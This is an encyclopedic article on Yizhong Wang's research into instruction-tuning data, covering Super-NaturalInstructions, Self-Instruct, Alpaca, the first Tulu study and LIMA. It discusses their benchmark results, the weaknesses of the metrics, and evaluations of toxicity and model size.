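# Yizhong Wang on instruction tuning and self-generated instruction data

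## Background and the Super-NaturalInstructions benchmark (to 2022)

Yizhong Wang is a computer scientist who studies the data used to train general language models to do what people ask. From 2022 on, he led or co-led several widely used datasets and open training recipes, including Super-NaturalInstructions, Self-Instruct and the first Tulu models. Researchers still disagree about what a language model learns from training on written requests paired with good responses, and the experiments behind these projects bear on that question.

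Wang earned a bachelor's degree at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in 2016 and a master's at Peking University in 2019. He then began a doctorate at the University of Washington, advised by Hannaneh Hajishirzi and Noah Smith. In his curriculum vitae, Wang (2024) lists internships at Baidu, Microsoft Research Asia and Meta, and three spells at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, the last as a student researcher from January 2023. There he co-led the later training stages of OLMo, Ai2's family of fully open language models, according to his University of Washington biography. He finished the doctorate in 2025. In his dissertation, *Scalable Data Paradigms for Steering General-Purpose Language Models*, Wang (2025) credits Swabha Swayamdipta, who mentored him on an early project about diagnosing datasets, with drawing him toward studying data in its own right.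 In April 2026, UT Austin's *Yizhong Wang* page still listed him as an incoming assistant professor of computer science.

### Pretraining, instruction tuning and ROUGE-L

In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, developers feed the model an enormous body of text and adjust its parameters so that it gets better at predicting missing or following words. For example, the adjustment raises the probability of "Paris" after "The capital of France is". A model with only this training is called a base model. It may contain a great deal of knowledge, but it has only been trained to continue text. If it is given "Write a short poem about rain.", it may well continue with "Write a short poem about snow.", since the web is full of lists of exercises.

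Post-training covers everything developers do to a model after pretraining, and instruction tuning is its simplest form. Developers collect requests paired with good responses, such as "Translate 'good morning' into French" with "Bonjour", and train the model to produce the responses. Nobody can write out every request in advance, so the method has limited value unless the model also handles kinds of requests that were missing from its training. By early 2022 there were signs that models could do this. OpenAI's InstructGPT, a further-trained version of its base model GPT-3, followed a wide range of requests. But OpenAI kept the training data private, so outsiders could not tell how much of the success came from the data and how much from other design choices.

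Testing this on hundreds of tasks at once requires a single automatic score. Wang's group used ROUGE-L, which measures the overlap between a model's answer and a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100. It finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed, then divides the length of that series by the length of each text and takes the harmonic mean of the two fractions. A high score doesn't always mean the model did the task. If a model is asked to correct "She go to school every day" and returns it unchanged, it shares five of six words with the reference, "She goes to school every day", so both fractions are 5/6 and it scores 83.

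### Building the benchmark

Super-NaturalInstructions grew out of Natural Instructions, a smaller set of 61 language tasks with 193,000 worked instances, which Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues had released in *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions*. They started from the idea that people can do an unfamiliar task after reading a description and a few examples. Researchers who build datasets already write such descriptions for crowdworkers, so Mishra and colleagues rewrote those guides in a common format.

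Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Super-NaturalInstructions*, expanded this to 1,616 tasks of 76 types, in 55 languages, with about 5 million instances. Wang and Swaroop Mishra were joint first authors, and Wang's dissertation names Daniel Khashabi, the last author, as a supervisor of his most influential projects. The tasks came from 88 contributors, some responding to a public call and others taking a course at Arizona State University. They drew on published datasets, by-products of earlier crowdsourcing, and small synthetic puzzles such as finding the longest palindrome in a string.

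Every task has a definition in plain language (57 words on average), a few positive examples with correct outputs, and a few negative examples with wrong ones. Most examples include a short explanation. In one task, about analogies between actions and tools, the definition gives the pattern "A : B. C : ?" and asks for the tool that fits action C. A positive example gives "eat : fork. cook : ?" with the answer "pan". A negative example gives "dig : shovel. wash : ?" with the answer "sink", and explains that a sink is not a tool one washes with. The model is then given instances to solve, such as "cut : knife. wash : ?", for which the dataset accepts "soap", "washcloth", "detergent" or "rag", while an answer of "sponge" would score zero.

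Quality control was fairly extensive for a volunteer effort. An automatic check looked for duplicates and badly unbalanced labels, and one or two other contributors then reviewed the task. A typical submission went through four to six rounds over several days. For the English tasks, three crowdworkers also commented on the wording, and one of the authors revised the definitions in response.

The benchmark is meant to test whether a model can do a task it never trained on from the task's instruction alone. Each task has an instruction and a set of input-output pairs, and the model should produce the right output when given the instruction and an input. Wang and colleagues picked 12 categories by hand, containing 154 tasks, and kept them for testing. The categories include textual entailment (whether one sentence follows from another), coreference (whom a word like "she" refers to), title generation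 and grammar correction. 119 of the tasks are in English and 35 are in other languages. They also removed any training task that drew on the same source dataset as a test task, because it might have exposed the model to the test passages. This left 757 training tasks for the English track.

### Tk-Instruct against larger models

The group trained Tk-Instruct on those 757 tasks, starting from Google's T5, a base model with 11 billion parameters in its largest version. Each training input consists of the task definition, two positive examples and the instance to solve, and the model learns to produce the output. Training took only four hours on Google's TPU chips, with 1,000 steps of 1,024 examples each.

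The comparison models and two deliberately simple baselines received the same layout of a definition plus two examples. One baseline copies the input, and the other copies the answer from a random example. To estimate the ceiling on performance, Wang and his colleagues trained T5 directly on the test tasks, with 1,000 labelled instances of each.

| System | Parameters | ROUGE-L, 119 unseen English tasks |
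|---|---|---|
| Copy the input | – | 14.2 |
| Copy an example's answer | – | 28.5 |
| T5, language-modelling version | 11B | 30.2 |
| T0 (T5 tuned on another prompt collection) | 11B | 32.3 |
| GPT-3 | 175B | 45.0 |
| InstructGPT | 175B | 52.1 |
| Tk-Instruct | 11B | 62.0 |
| T5 trained on the test tasks | 11B | 74.3 |

Tk-Instruct beat InstructGPT, a model sixteen times its size, by 9.9 points. Instruction tuning on other tasks raised T5's score from 30.2 to 62.0, closing about 72% of the gap to a model trained directly on the test tasks. That is a large effect for four hours of training, and it is hard to explain unless something general carried over from the training tasks to the unseen ones. A multilingual version beat InstructGPT by more on the 35 non-English tasks, 66.1 to 52.8, although InstructGPT did little better there than copying a random example's answer, which scored 50.3.

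The lead over InstructGPT should be discounted somewhat, however, because Tk-Instruct had trained on thousands of prompts in exactly the layout of the test, and InstructGPT had not. The T0 result suggests how much this can matter. T0 is also an instruction-tuned T5 of the same size, yet it scored only 2.1 points above the untuned model, and Wang and colleagues suspect this is because its training prompts differed in style from theirs. They also note that InstructGPT's private training data may have overlapped with the test tasks, which would favor InstructGPT. Because of cost, they scored GPT-3 and InstructGPT on only 20 instances per task, against up to 100 for the others.

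The copying problem from the school sentence above also affects the real ROUGE-L results. On grammar correction, copying the input scores 87, InstructGPT scores 86, and both Tk-Instruct and the directly trained ceiling score 88, so ROUGE-L is almost useless for judging which models can correct grammar. The problem is milder in question rewriting, where copying scores 63 and Tk-Instruct scores 70. It mostly disappears on classification tasks, where the right answer is a word or a digit and ROUGE-L closely tracks accuracy.

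Super-NaturalInstructions also compares its metric, ROUGE-L, with human judgments. Crowdworkers saw model answers alongside the reference answers for 60 of the English test tasks, ten instances each, and marked whether the model's answer was at least as good. The 11-billion-parameter Tk-Instruct passed 76.9% of the time, InstructGPT 64.6%, T0 40.0% and input-copying 15.2%. The correlation with ROUGE-L across systems was 0.998, but this is less impressive than it sounds because there were only five systems and their scores were mostly far apart. The two closest systems changed order, with the 3-billion-parameter Tk-Instruct 2.2 points ahead of InstructGPT on ROUGE-L but half a point behind it in the crowdworkers' ratings. The human judgments support the 11B model's ranking, but gaps of two or three points on the benchmark probably should not be given much weight.

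### More tasks, more examples or a bigger model

After showing that the method works, the group tested what makes it work by separately varying the number of training tasks, the number of examples per task and the size of the model. They used the 3-billion-parameter T5 for the first two experiments.

The score rose with the number of tasks, from 43.7 with the smallest selection to 54.3 with all 757. Each doubling of the number of tasks added roughly the same amount. From 128 tasks (48.4) to 757, the gain was about 2.3 points per doubling.

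Adding more examples of the same tasks stopped helping after a point. The score rose from 48.5 to 54.7 as the number of examples per task increased to 64, then stayed between 53.2 and 53.7 with larger numbers. This was surprising because in ordinary supervised learning more labelled examples usually produce a better model. Sixty-four examples for each of 757 tasks is about 48,000 examples, a tiny part of the 5 million in the collection. Wang and colleagues warn that the extra examples lengthen training and risk overfitting to the training tasks. A natural interpretation, which the experiment does not prove, is that a few dozen examples are enough for the model to learn what a task is, and further improvement requires different tasks.

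The score also rose with model size, from 40.1 to 42.1, 48.0, 54.3 and 62.0 across the five sizes of T5. These results contradict a claim by Hanwei Xu and colleagues earlier in 2022 that model size hardly matters once the number of tasks is very large.

Training on about six times as many tasks made up for using a model about a quarter of the size. T5-large, with roughly 0.8 billion parameters, scored 48.0 after training on all 757 tasks, while the 3-billion-parameter T5 scored 48.4 after training on only 128. This was good news for university groups and non-profits, since a community can write more tasks but mostly cannot afford to train huge models.

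But adding tasks also takes a lot of work. It took 88 people and several rounds of review per task to reach 1,616. Tk-Instruct still scores 12.3 points below the directly trained ceiling. If the 11B model gained from new tasks at the same rate as the 3B one, and the gain per doubling stayed constant, closing that gap would take more than five further doublings, to around 30,000 training tasks. This is a crude extrapolation, and the gain per doubling might well change.

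### Which parts of the instruction matter

The authors also trained separate 3B models on different parts of the instruction, then tested each model on the other formats.

| Trained on | Tested on definition only | Tested on two examples only | Tested on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition only | 45.0 | 36.4 | 46.4 |
| Two examples only | 22.4 | 49.3 | 52.3 |
| Both | 42.1 | 49.0 | 54.3 |

The definition and the examples each helped, and combining them worked best. Adding more did little. Two negative examples left the score at 54.3, explanations lowered it to 52.6, and the definition with four positive examples scored 53.5. This was slightly awkward because the negative examples and explanations had been a distinctive feature of the collection, though the authors leave open the possibility that larger models might make better use of them.

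In the table, a model trained only on examples scored 22.4 when given only a definition, half the score of a model trained on definitions. A model trained only on definitions and given only examples scored 13 points lower than one trained on examples. At least part of what these models learned seems to be how to read one particular layout, since a general skill of working out what the user wants should survive such a change better. The model trained on both parts lost very little when either was missing, which suggests that varying the format of the training data greatly reduces the problem.

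A mismatch between training format and test format can lower scores by more than 20 points within a single family of models, which is larger than Tk-Instruct's 9.9-point lead over InstructGPT. The comparison shows that a much smaller model trained on public data can win on this benchmark, but it gives little reason to think that Tk-Instruct was the better general assistant.

The content of the tasks is a further reason for caution. Most are standard exercises from language-processing research, including those in the test categories, which were new to the model. Many answers are a single word or digit. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the skew toward short responses and toward English, and say that the thin coverage of rarer tasks hinders building general-purpose models. People ask assistants for letters, plans, code and advice, which a collection built largely from existing datasets seldom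 contains. Models trained on this data later did poorly in open-ended chat. The 119 English test tasks stayed in use longer than Tk-Instruct itself, and Wang soon used them again to test a model trained on instructions that a language model had written.

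## Self-Instruct: a model writes its own instruction data (2022–2023)

Super-NaturalInstructions took 88 people to write, and most of its tasks still came from existing research datasets. In *SELF-INSTRUCT*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) gave most of this work to a language model. They had GPT-3 invent requests and answer them, discarded the obviously bad results, and trained the same model on what remained. Wang was the first author, and five of his six co-authors had also worked on Super-NaturalInstructions.

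### The pipeline, with one task as an example

The human contribution is 175 seed tasks, each with one instruction and one worked answer. The authors and their labmates wrote them without consulting existing datasets. They aimed for variety because GPT-3 is more likely to generate coding tasks, for example, if the pool already includes some.

To get new instructions, the program picks eight from the pool, six human-written and two that GPT-3 generated earlier. It puts them in a numbered list under the heading "Come up with a series of tasks:" and ends the list with an empty "Task 9:". Because a base model tends to follow one exercise with another, GPT-3 continues the list with new tasks, up to the fifteenth at most.

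One of the instructions GPT-3 produced was "Give me a quote from a famous person on this topic." GPT-3 then labeled the instruction as a classification task or not, using a prompt with 31 seed instructions marked "Yes" or "No". A classification task is one with a small, fixed set of possible answers. A request for a quote has no such set, so it went into the non-classification group.

For tasks in that group, GPT-3 writes an input and then an output, following complete examples from the seed set. Here the input was the topic "The importance of being honest", and the output was "Honesty is the first chapter in the book of wisdom", credited to Thomas Jefferson. Jefferson did write this in a letter, so GPT-3 presumably learned the line in pretraining.

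Writing the input first works badly for classification. When the task was to detect grammar errors, GPT-3 usually wrote a grammatical sentence, so most examples would have had the same answer, and a model trained on them could do well by always giving that answer. For classification tasks, Wang and colleagues therefore had GPT-3 list the possible labels first and then write an input to fit each one. For an instruction about whether a text is for or against abortion, it wrote the label "Pro-abortion" and then a sentence supporting a woman's right to choose. This guarantees some examples of every label that GPT-3 lists, though Wang and colleagues still mention unbalanced labels as a problem with the method.

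Finally, the program filters the results. A new instruction enters the pool only if its ROUGE-L similarity to every existing instruction is below 0.7, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the pool already had "Give me a quote from a famous person about this topic", the program would discard the new instruction, which shares ten of eleven words with it and would score 0.91. "Tell me a joke about this topic" scores only 0.44 against the new instruction, so the pool could hold both. Because the rule compares only wording, "Find something a well-known figure said about the subject below" would easily pass, although it asks for the same thing as the new instruction.

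The program also drops instructions that mention images or graphs, very long or very short instructions, duplicate examples, and outputs that merely repeat the input. It adds the rest to the pool and repeats the cycle.

The group then used OpenAI's finetuning service to train GPT-3 on the collected data, making two passes over it. They formatted the examples in several ways, such as with and without the words "Task:" and "Input:", to keep the model from depending on one format. Generating the data cost about $600, and training on all of it cost $338. OpenAI did not disclose how its service trained the model, including which parameters it updated, so outsiders could not fully reproduce this step.

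### What GPT-3 wrote

The pipeline produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 worked examples. The instructions average 16 words, compared with 57 for the definitions in Super-NaturalInstructions, and many are closer to what people ask of an assistant. Examples include writing a letter from a cat to its owner, explaining how to tie shoelaces, and describing a video game using only verbs. For *The Legend of Zelda*, GPT-3 answered "Explore, fight, solve, upgrade, repeat". The 20 most common main verbs, each with its four most common objects, account for only 14% of the instructions, so the collection doesn't just repeat a few patterns.

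The answers are much worse than the instructions. One of the authors checked 200 randomly chosen instructions with one example each:

| Question | Yes |
|---|---|
| Does the instruction describe a valid task? | 92% |
| Is the input appropriate? | 79% |
| Is the output correct and acceptable? | 58% |
| Is everything valid? | 54% |

If the sample is representative, nearly half of the training data had something wrong with it. One instruction was "What is your salary?", and the output was Python code that returns a variable named "salary". Another was to find the candidate with the highest salary from rows of unexplained numbers, and GPT-3 answered "Highest salary". The checker was also fairly lenient. A request to generate a random password got a Python function for generating passwords, and the checker passed it on all counts.

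Wang and colleagues argue that most of the faulty examples have the right format or are partly correct, so they can still teach a model to follow instructions. This is plausible if the training mostly shows a model how to respond, but faulty examples would be a bad way to teach facts or arithmetic.

### Results on unseen tasks and on user requests

The first test used the 119 unseen English tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, this time with the task definition but no examples in the prompt. For the second, some of the authors wrote 252 requests that users might make, on subjects such as email, social media, entertainment and programming. Two of these authors graded each answer from A (valid and satisfying) to D (irrelevant or invalid) without knowing which model it came from. In the table, A and B count as acceptable. For comparison, the group also trained GPT-3 on about 50,000 examples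 from each of two human-written collections, the T0 prompts and Super-NaturalInstructions.

| System | ROUGE-L, 119 unseen tasks | Acceptable answers, out of 252 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, no further training | 6.8 | 1 |
| GPT-3 + T0 data | 37.9 | 75 |
| GPT-3 + Super-NaturalInstructions data | 49.5 | 104 |
| GPT-3 + Self-Instruct data | 39.9 | 161 |
| GPT-3 + both of the last two | 51.6 | 137 |
| InstructGPT-001 | 40.8 | 173 |
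| InstructGPT-002 | – | 208 |
| InstructGPT-003 | – | 222 |

The paper's main result is the rise in GPT-3's ROUGE-L score from 6.8 to 39.9, within a point of InstructGPT-001, which OpenAI had trained with human annotations and private user data. But the starting score is so low partly because of how ROUGE-L works. Even copying the input scores higher, at 14.2. Wang and colleagues found that plain GPT-3 usually produced irrelevant, repetitive text and failed to stop, which lowers ROUGE-L sharply. A model that gives a correct one-word answer followed by fifty other words scores about 4 instead of 100. Some of the 33-point gain must therefore come from learning to give an answer and stop, which is useful in an assistant but a much smaller achievement than learning to do the tasks.

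Of the 252 user requests, the self-trained GPT-3 answered 161 acceptably and InstructGPT-001 answered 173. This difference of 4.8 percentage points is the "5% gap" in the paper's abstract, and chance could explain it. The gap is slightly wider for A grades alone, at 112 against 128. The two newer versions of InstructGPT did much better than both models, so the claim of near-parity applies only to the oldest version. Wang and colleagues chose that version as the main comparison because it came from supervised training, like their own model, while the newer versions also used more data or other algorithms.

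Adding the Super-NaturalInstructions data to the Self-Instruct data raised the ROUGE-L score by almost 12 points but lowered the number of acceptable answers from 161 to 137. So a model can improve on the benchmark while getting worse at the requests people are likely to make, which is a serious problem for anyone using the benchmark to choose training data.

The second test has its own bias, though. People from the same group wrote the seed tasks and the test requests, and the seeds resemble these requests more than they resemble the benchmark's instructions (average ROUGE-L similarity to the closest match is 0.34 against 0.21). This probably gave Self-Instruct some advantage over the two human-written collections. The graders were also authors of the paper, but they could not see which model had written each answer. They agreed fairly well on which answers were acceptable, with a Cohen's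 kappa of 0.75 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

### More data or better answers

Wang and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on subsets of the data and measured the share of its responses to the same 252 requests that earned an A. Plain GPT-3 earned none. Training on just the 175 seed tasks raised the share to 31.0%, and training on all the generated data raised it to 44.4%. The share barely rose after about 16,000 instructions, and performance on the Super-NaturalInstructions tasks stopped improving after a few hundred.

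The 175 hand-written seed examples produced about 70% of the total improvement in A grades, and the 52,000 generated instructions produced the rest. The seeds alone did slightly better than 50,000 examples from Super-NaturalInstructions, which reached 29.4%. That comparison calls for some caution because the seeds resemble the test requests, but the result is still striking for such a tiny dataset.

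Improving the answers helped more than adding instructions. The group kept GPT-3's instructions and inputs, had InstructGPT-003 rewrite all the outputs, and trained GPT-3 on the result. The share of responses graded A rose from 44.4% to 54.4%, slightly above InstructGPT-001's 50.8%. This suggests that the bad answers in the original data hurt the model, even if a model can learn something from them.

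### Why it works: H1 and H2

It is odd that a model can improve by training on its own output, especially when so much of the output is wrong. The first version of the paper, from December 2022, had a section called "Why does Self-Instruct work?" (section 6.1), which set out two extreme hypotheses about the role of human feedback in instruction tuning:

- **H1:** Human feedback is necessary, because models have to learn things that they did not learn in pretraining.
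- **H2:** Human feedback is optional, because models are already familiar with instructions from pretraining. Training on it is a light adjustment, and some other process might replace it.

The authors thought the truth was in between but closer to H2, particularly for larger models. The idea that models already know a lot about instructions was a main motivation for the method, and they took its success as support. The passage is missing from the final version of May 2023, and Wang did not restore it in his dissertation, where he describes Self-Instruct as a demonstration of "model self-improvement". The authors may have cut it for reasons other than a change of mind, but H2 remains a conjecture from an early draft, not a finding of the published paper.

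In the earlier benchmark paper, plain GPT-3 scored 45.0 on the same 119 tasks when the prompt included the definition and two worked examples, 5 points higher than the self-trained GPT-3 scored with the definition alone. GPT-3 could evidently do a fair amount of this work before Self-Instruct, and the score of 6.8 badly understates what it had learned in pretraining.

This doesn't show that two examples in a prompt are better than training, because the two setups differ. The examples show the label names and the expected answer length, and copying the answer from a random example already scores 28.5. InstructGPT also scored higher with examples (52.1) than without them (40.8). The benchmark paper also scored GPT-3 on fewer instances per task. A proper comparison would give the self-trained GPT-3 the same two examples, but Wang and colleagues do not report that score.

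The 45.0 and the large effect of the 175 seeds support one of H2's two claims, that pretraining supplies most of what a model needs to follow ordinary instructions. They give much weaker support to the other, that human feedback is replaceable. People wrote the seeds, and the pipeline cannot start without them. Human feedback may also explain some of the 61 additional requests that InstructGPT-003 handled acceptably, although OpenAI had changed several things at once and nobody outside the company could separate their effects.

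### Alpaca and the turn to distillation

The experiment with rewritten outputs was distillation, in which one model trains on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. In Self-Instruct itself, GPT-3 both generated the data and was trained on it. The distinction soon became important because the best-known project to use the pipeline generated its data with a stronger model than the one it trained.

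In March 2023, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) described *Alpaca*, a Stanford model. They used the 175 seed tasks to prompt OpenAI's text-davinci-003 (the same model as InstructGPT-003), which wrote 52,000 instructions and their answers. They then used this data to train the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, a base model that Meta had just released to researchers.

Stanford could use a simpler pipeline because its data came from a model that already followed instructions. According to the notes published with the code, Stanford wrote a new prompt that stated the requirements explicitly. The pipeline requested 20 instructions at a time, generated one example for each, and did not handle classification tasks separately. Generating the data cost less than $500. Training took three hours on eight A100 chips and cost less than $100.

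In a blind test, five student authors compared Alpaca with text-davinci-003 on the requests from the Self-Instruct paper. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. The result surprised the authors, who acknowledged that the test was limited in scale and diversity. The near-tie on short everyday requests evidently did not mean that the two models knew equally much, because the authors also reported that Alpaca made things up more often than text-davinci-003. For example, it gave Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, which has been wrong since 1974.

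Taori and colleagues prohibited commercial use of Alpaca because LLaMA's license was non-commercial, OpenAI's terms barred using its outputs to develop competing models, and Alpaca lacked adequate safety measures. Replacing LLaMA with a freely licensed base model would not have removed OpenAI's restriction, which applied because an OpenAI model was the teacher. The team later took down the public demo, citing hosting costs and weaknesses in their content filters.

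Alpaca is also poor evidence for H2 because it was distilled from text-davinci-003. OpenAI had trained that model to follow instructions, and InstructGPT's training used human annotations, so LLaMA benefited indirectly from human work when it learned from the model's answers. Alpaca showed that copying instruction-following from an existing assistant is very cheap, but not whether anyone could build the first such assistant without human feedback.

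### Limits of self-generated data

Wang and colleagues had three main worries about their method. They expected it to help most on tasks that are common in pretraining data and little on unusual requests. They feared that repeated generation would amplify social biases, such as stereotypes about race or gender. They also thought the method might work best with large models, which would exclude groups with little computing power. The paper does not settle any of these concerns, because the group ran the full pipeline only on the largest GPT-3.

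Later work added self-assessment. In *I-SHEEP* (2024), a base model generates instruction examples from a small seed set, rates their quality, and trains on those that pass a filter, over several rounds. The reported gains over the base model average 24.8% on code generation, 12.0% on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA and 20.3% on the reading-comprehension benchmark SQuAD. As with GPT-3's 6.8, some of this could come from learning to answer in the expected form, because the base model had no instruction tuning.

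By 2025 the subject was broad enough for Wang to co-teach a half-day tutorial on it at the Association for Computational Linguistics conference in Vienna. Viswanathan, Yue and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Synthetic Data in the Era of LLMs* that most work on generating data with language models was still "ad hoc" and tended to reinvent older methods. Their reading list includes Self-Instruct, Alpaca and a 2024 paper by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues on "model collapse". That paper found that when each generation of models trains on the previous one's output, the rarer parts of the original data gradually disappear. This resembles the worry about rare tasks, although Self-Instruct trains GPT-3 only once and keeps human-written seeds in every prompt.

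The tutorial opened with the question of how to evaluate data quality. Wang had tried to answer it directly in 2023 by training the same base model on one instruction dataset at a time and comparing the results. In that study, the original Self-Instruct data made LLaMA worse.

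## What each dataset taught: the first Tulu study and the superficial alignment hypothesis (2023–2026)

In spring 2023 Alpaca was one of several cheap open models that seemed to be catching up with commercial ones. Another was Vicuna, a LLaMA model trained on chatbot conversations that users had shared online. Its developers advertised it as having 90% of ChatGPT's quality, as judged by GPT-4. In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) argued that such claims were based on too few tasks and relied too heavily on ratings by other language models. They wanted evaluations to include tests of knowledge and reasoning with definite answers. Wang and Hamish Ivison were joint first authors, and the group came from Ai2 and the University of Washington.

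### Twelve datasets, one base model

The group trained LLaMA 13B separately on each of twelve public datasets. The datasets included Super-NaturalInstructions, Self-Instruct and Alpaca; Flan V2, a larger Google collection of research tasks; and Dolly and Open Assistant, which people wrote from scratch. Others were Code-Alpaca, programming tasks made by Alpaca's method; ShareGPT, the kind of shared conversations behind Vicuna; and a dataset of chain-of-thought answers, which include the reasoning before the result.

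Wang and colleagues converted everything to one chat format, with a marker before each turn by the user or the assistant. The model reads the whole conversation, but the training loss counts only the assistant's tokens (words or pieces of words):

L = −Σ log p(token | all earlier tokens), summed over the assistant's tokens

The model therefore learns to produce only the responses, not the user's messages. Each run made two passes over its dataset, but the datasets ranged from 15,011 examples in Dolly to 210,311 in Baize, a set of conversations that ChatGPT held with itself, so a dataset could look better partly because it was bigger. Size probably doesn't explain much of the pattern, since Baize did rather poorly.

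Five benchmarks tested specific abilities. MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, GSM8K has grade-school maths problems, and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) has 23 difficult reasoning tasks. TyDiQA has questions in 11 languages, each about a passage given to the model. In HumanEval, the model writes short Python programs, and the score here reflects the chance that at least one of ten attempts works.

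| LLaMA 13B trained on | Knowledge (MMLU) | Maths (GSM8K) | Reasoning (BBH) | Languages (TyDiQA) | Code (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 42.3 | 14.5 | 39.3 | 43.2 | 28.6 |
| Chain-of-thought | 44.2 | 40.0 | 41.9 | 47.8 | 23.7 |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 49.7 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 50.2 | 12.9 |
| Self-Instruct | 30.4 | 11.0 | 30.7 | 41.3 | 12.5 |
| Alpaca | 45.0 | 9.5 | 36.6 | 31.1 | 29.9 |
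| Alpaca with GPT-4's answers | 46.9 | 16.5 | 38.8 | 23.5 | 36.6 |
| Code-Alpaca | 42.5 | 13.5 | 35.6 | 38.9 | 34.2 |
| ShareGPT | 49.3 | 27.0 | 40.4 | 30.5 | 34.1 |
| Tulu mixture | 49.3 | 40.5 | 43.3 | 45.6 | 35.9 |

No dataset gave the best score on every benchmark. Chain-of-thought data nearly tripled the maths score but lowered the code score, while Code-Alpaca raised the code score and slightly lowered the maths score. Small differences in maths scores mean little, because the group used only 200 of the 1,319 test problems, so each problem counts for half a point.

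The untuned LLaMA 13B averages 33.6 across the five benchmarks, and only four of the twelve datasets improve on that: chain-of-thought (39.5), ShareGPT (36.3), Flan V2 (35.1) and, barely, Dolly (33.9). Most of the popular instruction datasets of early 2023 made the model somewhat worse at these tests, even if they made it much more pleasant to talk to.

The original Self-Instruct data lowered all five scores. Its MMLU score of 30.4 was not far above the 25 expected from random guessing, and adding five example questions to the prompt raised it only to 32.1. Wang and colleagues attributed this to the poor quality of the answers, which plain GPT-3 had generated. The two versions of Alpaca give the cleanest evidence on answer quality, since they share the same 52,002 prompts and differ only in which model generated the answers. Replacing text-davinci-003's answers with GPT-4's raised four of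 the five scores, including maths from 9.5 to 16.5 and code from 29.9 to 36.6. An earlier Self-Instruct experiment had also found that better answers to the same instructions produced a better model.

The exception was TyDiQA, where GPT-4's answers lowered the score from 31.1 to 23.5. Eight of the twelve datasets hurt performance on this benchmark, and Wang and colleagues suspect that training on mostly English data made the model forget other languages. Longer answers may also be a cause. TyDiQA is scored with F1, which measures word overlap with a short reference answer, so extra words lower the score even when the answer is right, as with ROUGE-L. ShareGPT, Open Assistant and the GPT-4 version of Alpaca have the longest responses of the twelve, and all three lowered the score by about ten points or more. Forgetting is a less convincing explanation for Open Assistant, which includes conversations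 in many languages.

Because different datasets improved different skills, the group combined seven of them: Flan V2, chain-of-thought, Dolly, Open Assistant, ShareGPT, Code-Alpaca and the GPT-4 version of Alpaca. They named the resulting models Tulu, after a hybrid camel. They left out Self-Instruct. They also left out Super-NaturalInstructions, because Flan V2 already contains most of its tasks. The mixture had the highest average score in the study, 45.2, compared with 42.0 for ShareGPT, the best single dataset. The averages include GPT-4's ratings of open-ended answers, but the mixture still ranks first without them. It had about 490,000 examples, more than twice as many as any single dataset, so the study can't fully separate the benefit of variety from that of quantity.

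### Base models, size and the gap to ChatGPT

The choice of base model mattered at least as much as the choice of data. The group trained four base models of about 7 billion parameters on the same Tulu mixture:

| Base model | Pretraining text (tokens) | Average after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| OPT | 180 billion | 22.2 |
| Pythia | 300 billion | 26.2 |
| LLaMA | 1 trillion | 38.3 |
| LLaMA-2 | 2 trillion | 45.7 |

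The order follows the amount of pretraining text, although the models differ in other ways too. With the same instruction data, LLaMA-2 at 7 billion parameters, which was pretrained on more text, did slightly better than the first LLaMA at 13 billion (45.2).

Larger models gained less from the mixture. The average gain over the untuned model on the five benchmarks was 9.5 points at 7B, 9.3 at 13B, 4.9 at 30B and 1.6 at 65B. Most of the gain at 65B came from maths, which rose by 9 points, while BBH fell by 3.7. Wang and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning does little for abilities that are already strong and can damage them if done carelessly.

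Tulu 65B averaged 56.7, against 72.3 for ChatGPT and 86.9 for GPT-4, so the claim that open models had caught up was far from true. The gap with ChatGPT was largest in coding, where Tulu scored 49.4 and ChatGPT scored 88.4. Wang and colleagues write that Tulu trails ChatGPT in every setting, but Tulu scored higher on TyDiQA, 56.6 to 51.9. Instruction tuning doesn't explain that lead, because untuned LLaMA 65B had already scored 56.8. The team also could not rule out that OpenAI had trained its models on some of the test questions, which would exaggerate the gap.

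### Toxic text and refusals

The team tested safety with ToxiGen, prompts designed to draw out hateful text about 14 groups of people, and used a separate model to classify the responses. Untuned LLaMA 13B produced toxic text 82.6% of the time. Training on Self-Instruct data raised the rate to 89.3% and Code-Alpaca raised it to 92.0%, while ShareGPT cut it to 2.5% and the Tulu mixture to 0.1%. Training on only the mixture's human-written datasets left the rate at 76.9%, so nearly all of the improvement came from adding data written by OpenAI's models.

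The 13B student wrote toxic text less often on this test than its teachers, ChatGPT (27.7% of the time) and GPT-4 (10.6%). Wang and colleagues suggest that the distilled models overlearned refusal and turn down anything mildly sensitive, whereas OpenAI's models balance refusal against being helpful. They did not test this, which would have required harmless requests about the same groups. TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, offers some indirect support, since a model that declines to answer says nothing false. When the ShareGPT model grew from 13B to 30B, the share of truthful answers rose from 68.5% to 81.4%, but the share of informative answers fell from 91.2% to 71.0%.

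The data did not reliably produce low toxicity either. After training on the same mixture, LLaMA-2 had a toxicity of 18.7% at 13B and 39.9% at 7B.

### LIMA and the superficial alignment hypothesis

A month before the Tulu study came out, *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gave the most influential account of what instruction tuning does. Its superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a model's knowledge and abilities "are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment teaches it which formats to use when talking to people. The hypothesis resembles H2, the conjecture in the first draft of Self-Instruct, but makes a more definite prediction. If alignment is mostly about style, a rather small set of examples should be enough.

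They tested this by training LLaMA 65B on 1,000 examples, including 400 answers from Stack Exchange, 200 wikiHow articles, 150 pieces of fiction from Reddit and 50 items from Super-NaturalInstructions. They wrote the other 200 themselves, aiming for a uniform tone. Crowdworkers compared LIMA's answers with those of other models on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA as good as or better than text-davinci-003 in 65% of cases, Google's Bard in 58% and GPT-4 in 43%. LIMA also beat a LLaMA 65B trained on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. In experiments with a 7B model, filtering for quality and using more varied prompts both helped, while adding more of the same data did little.

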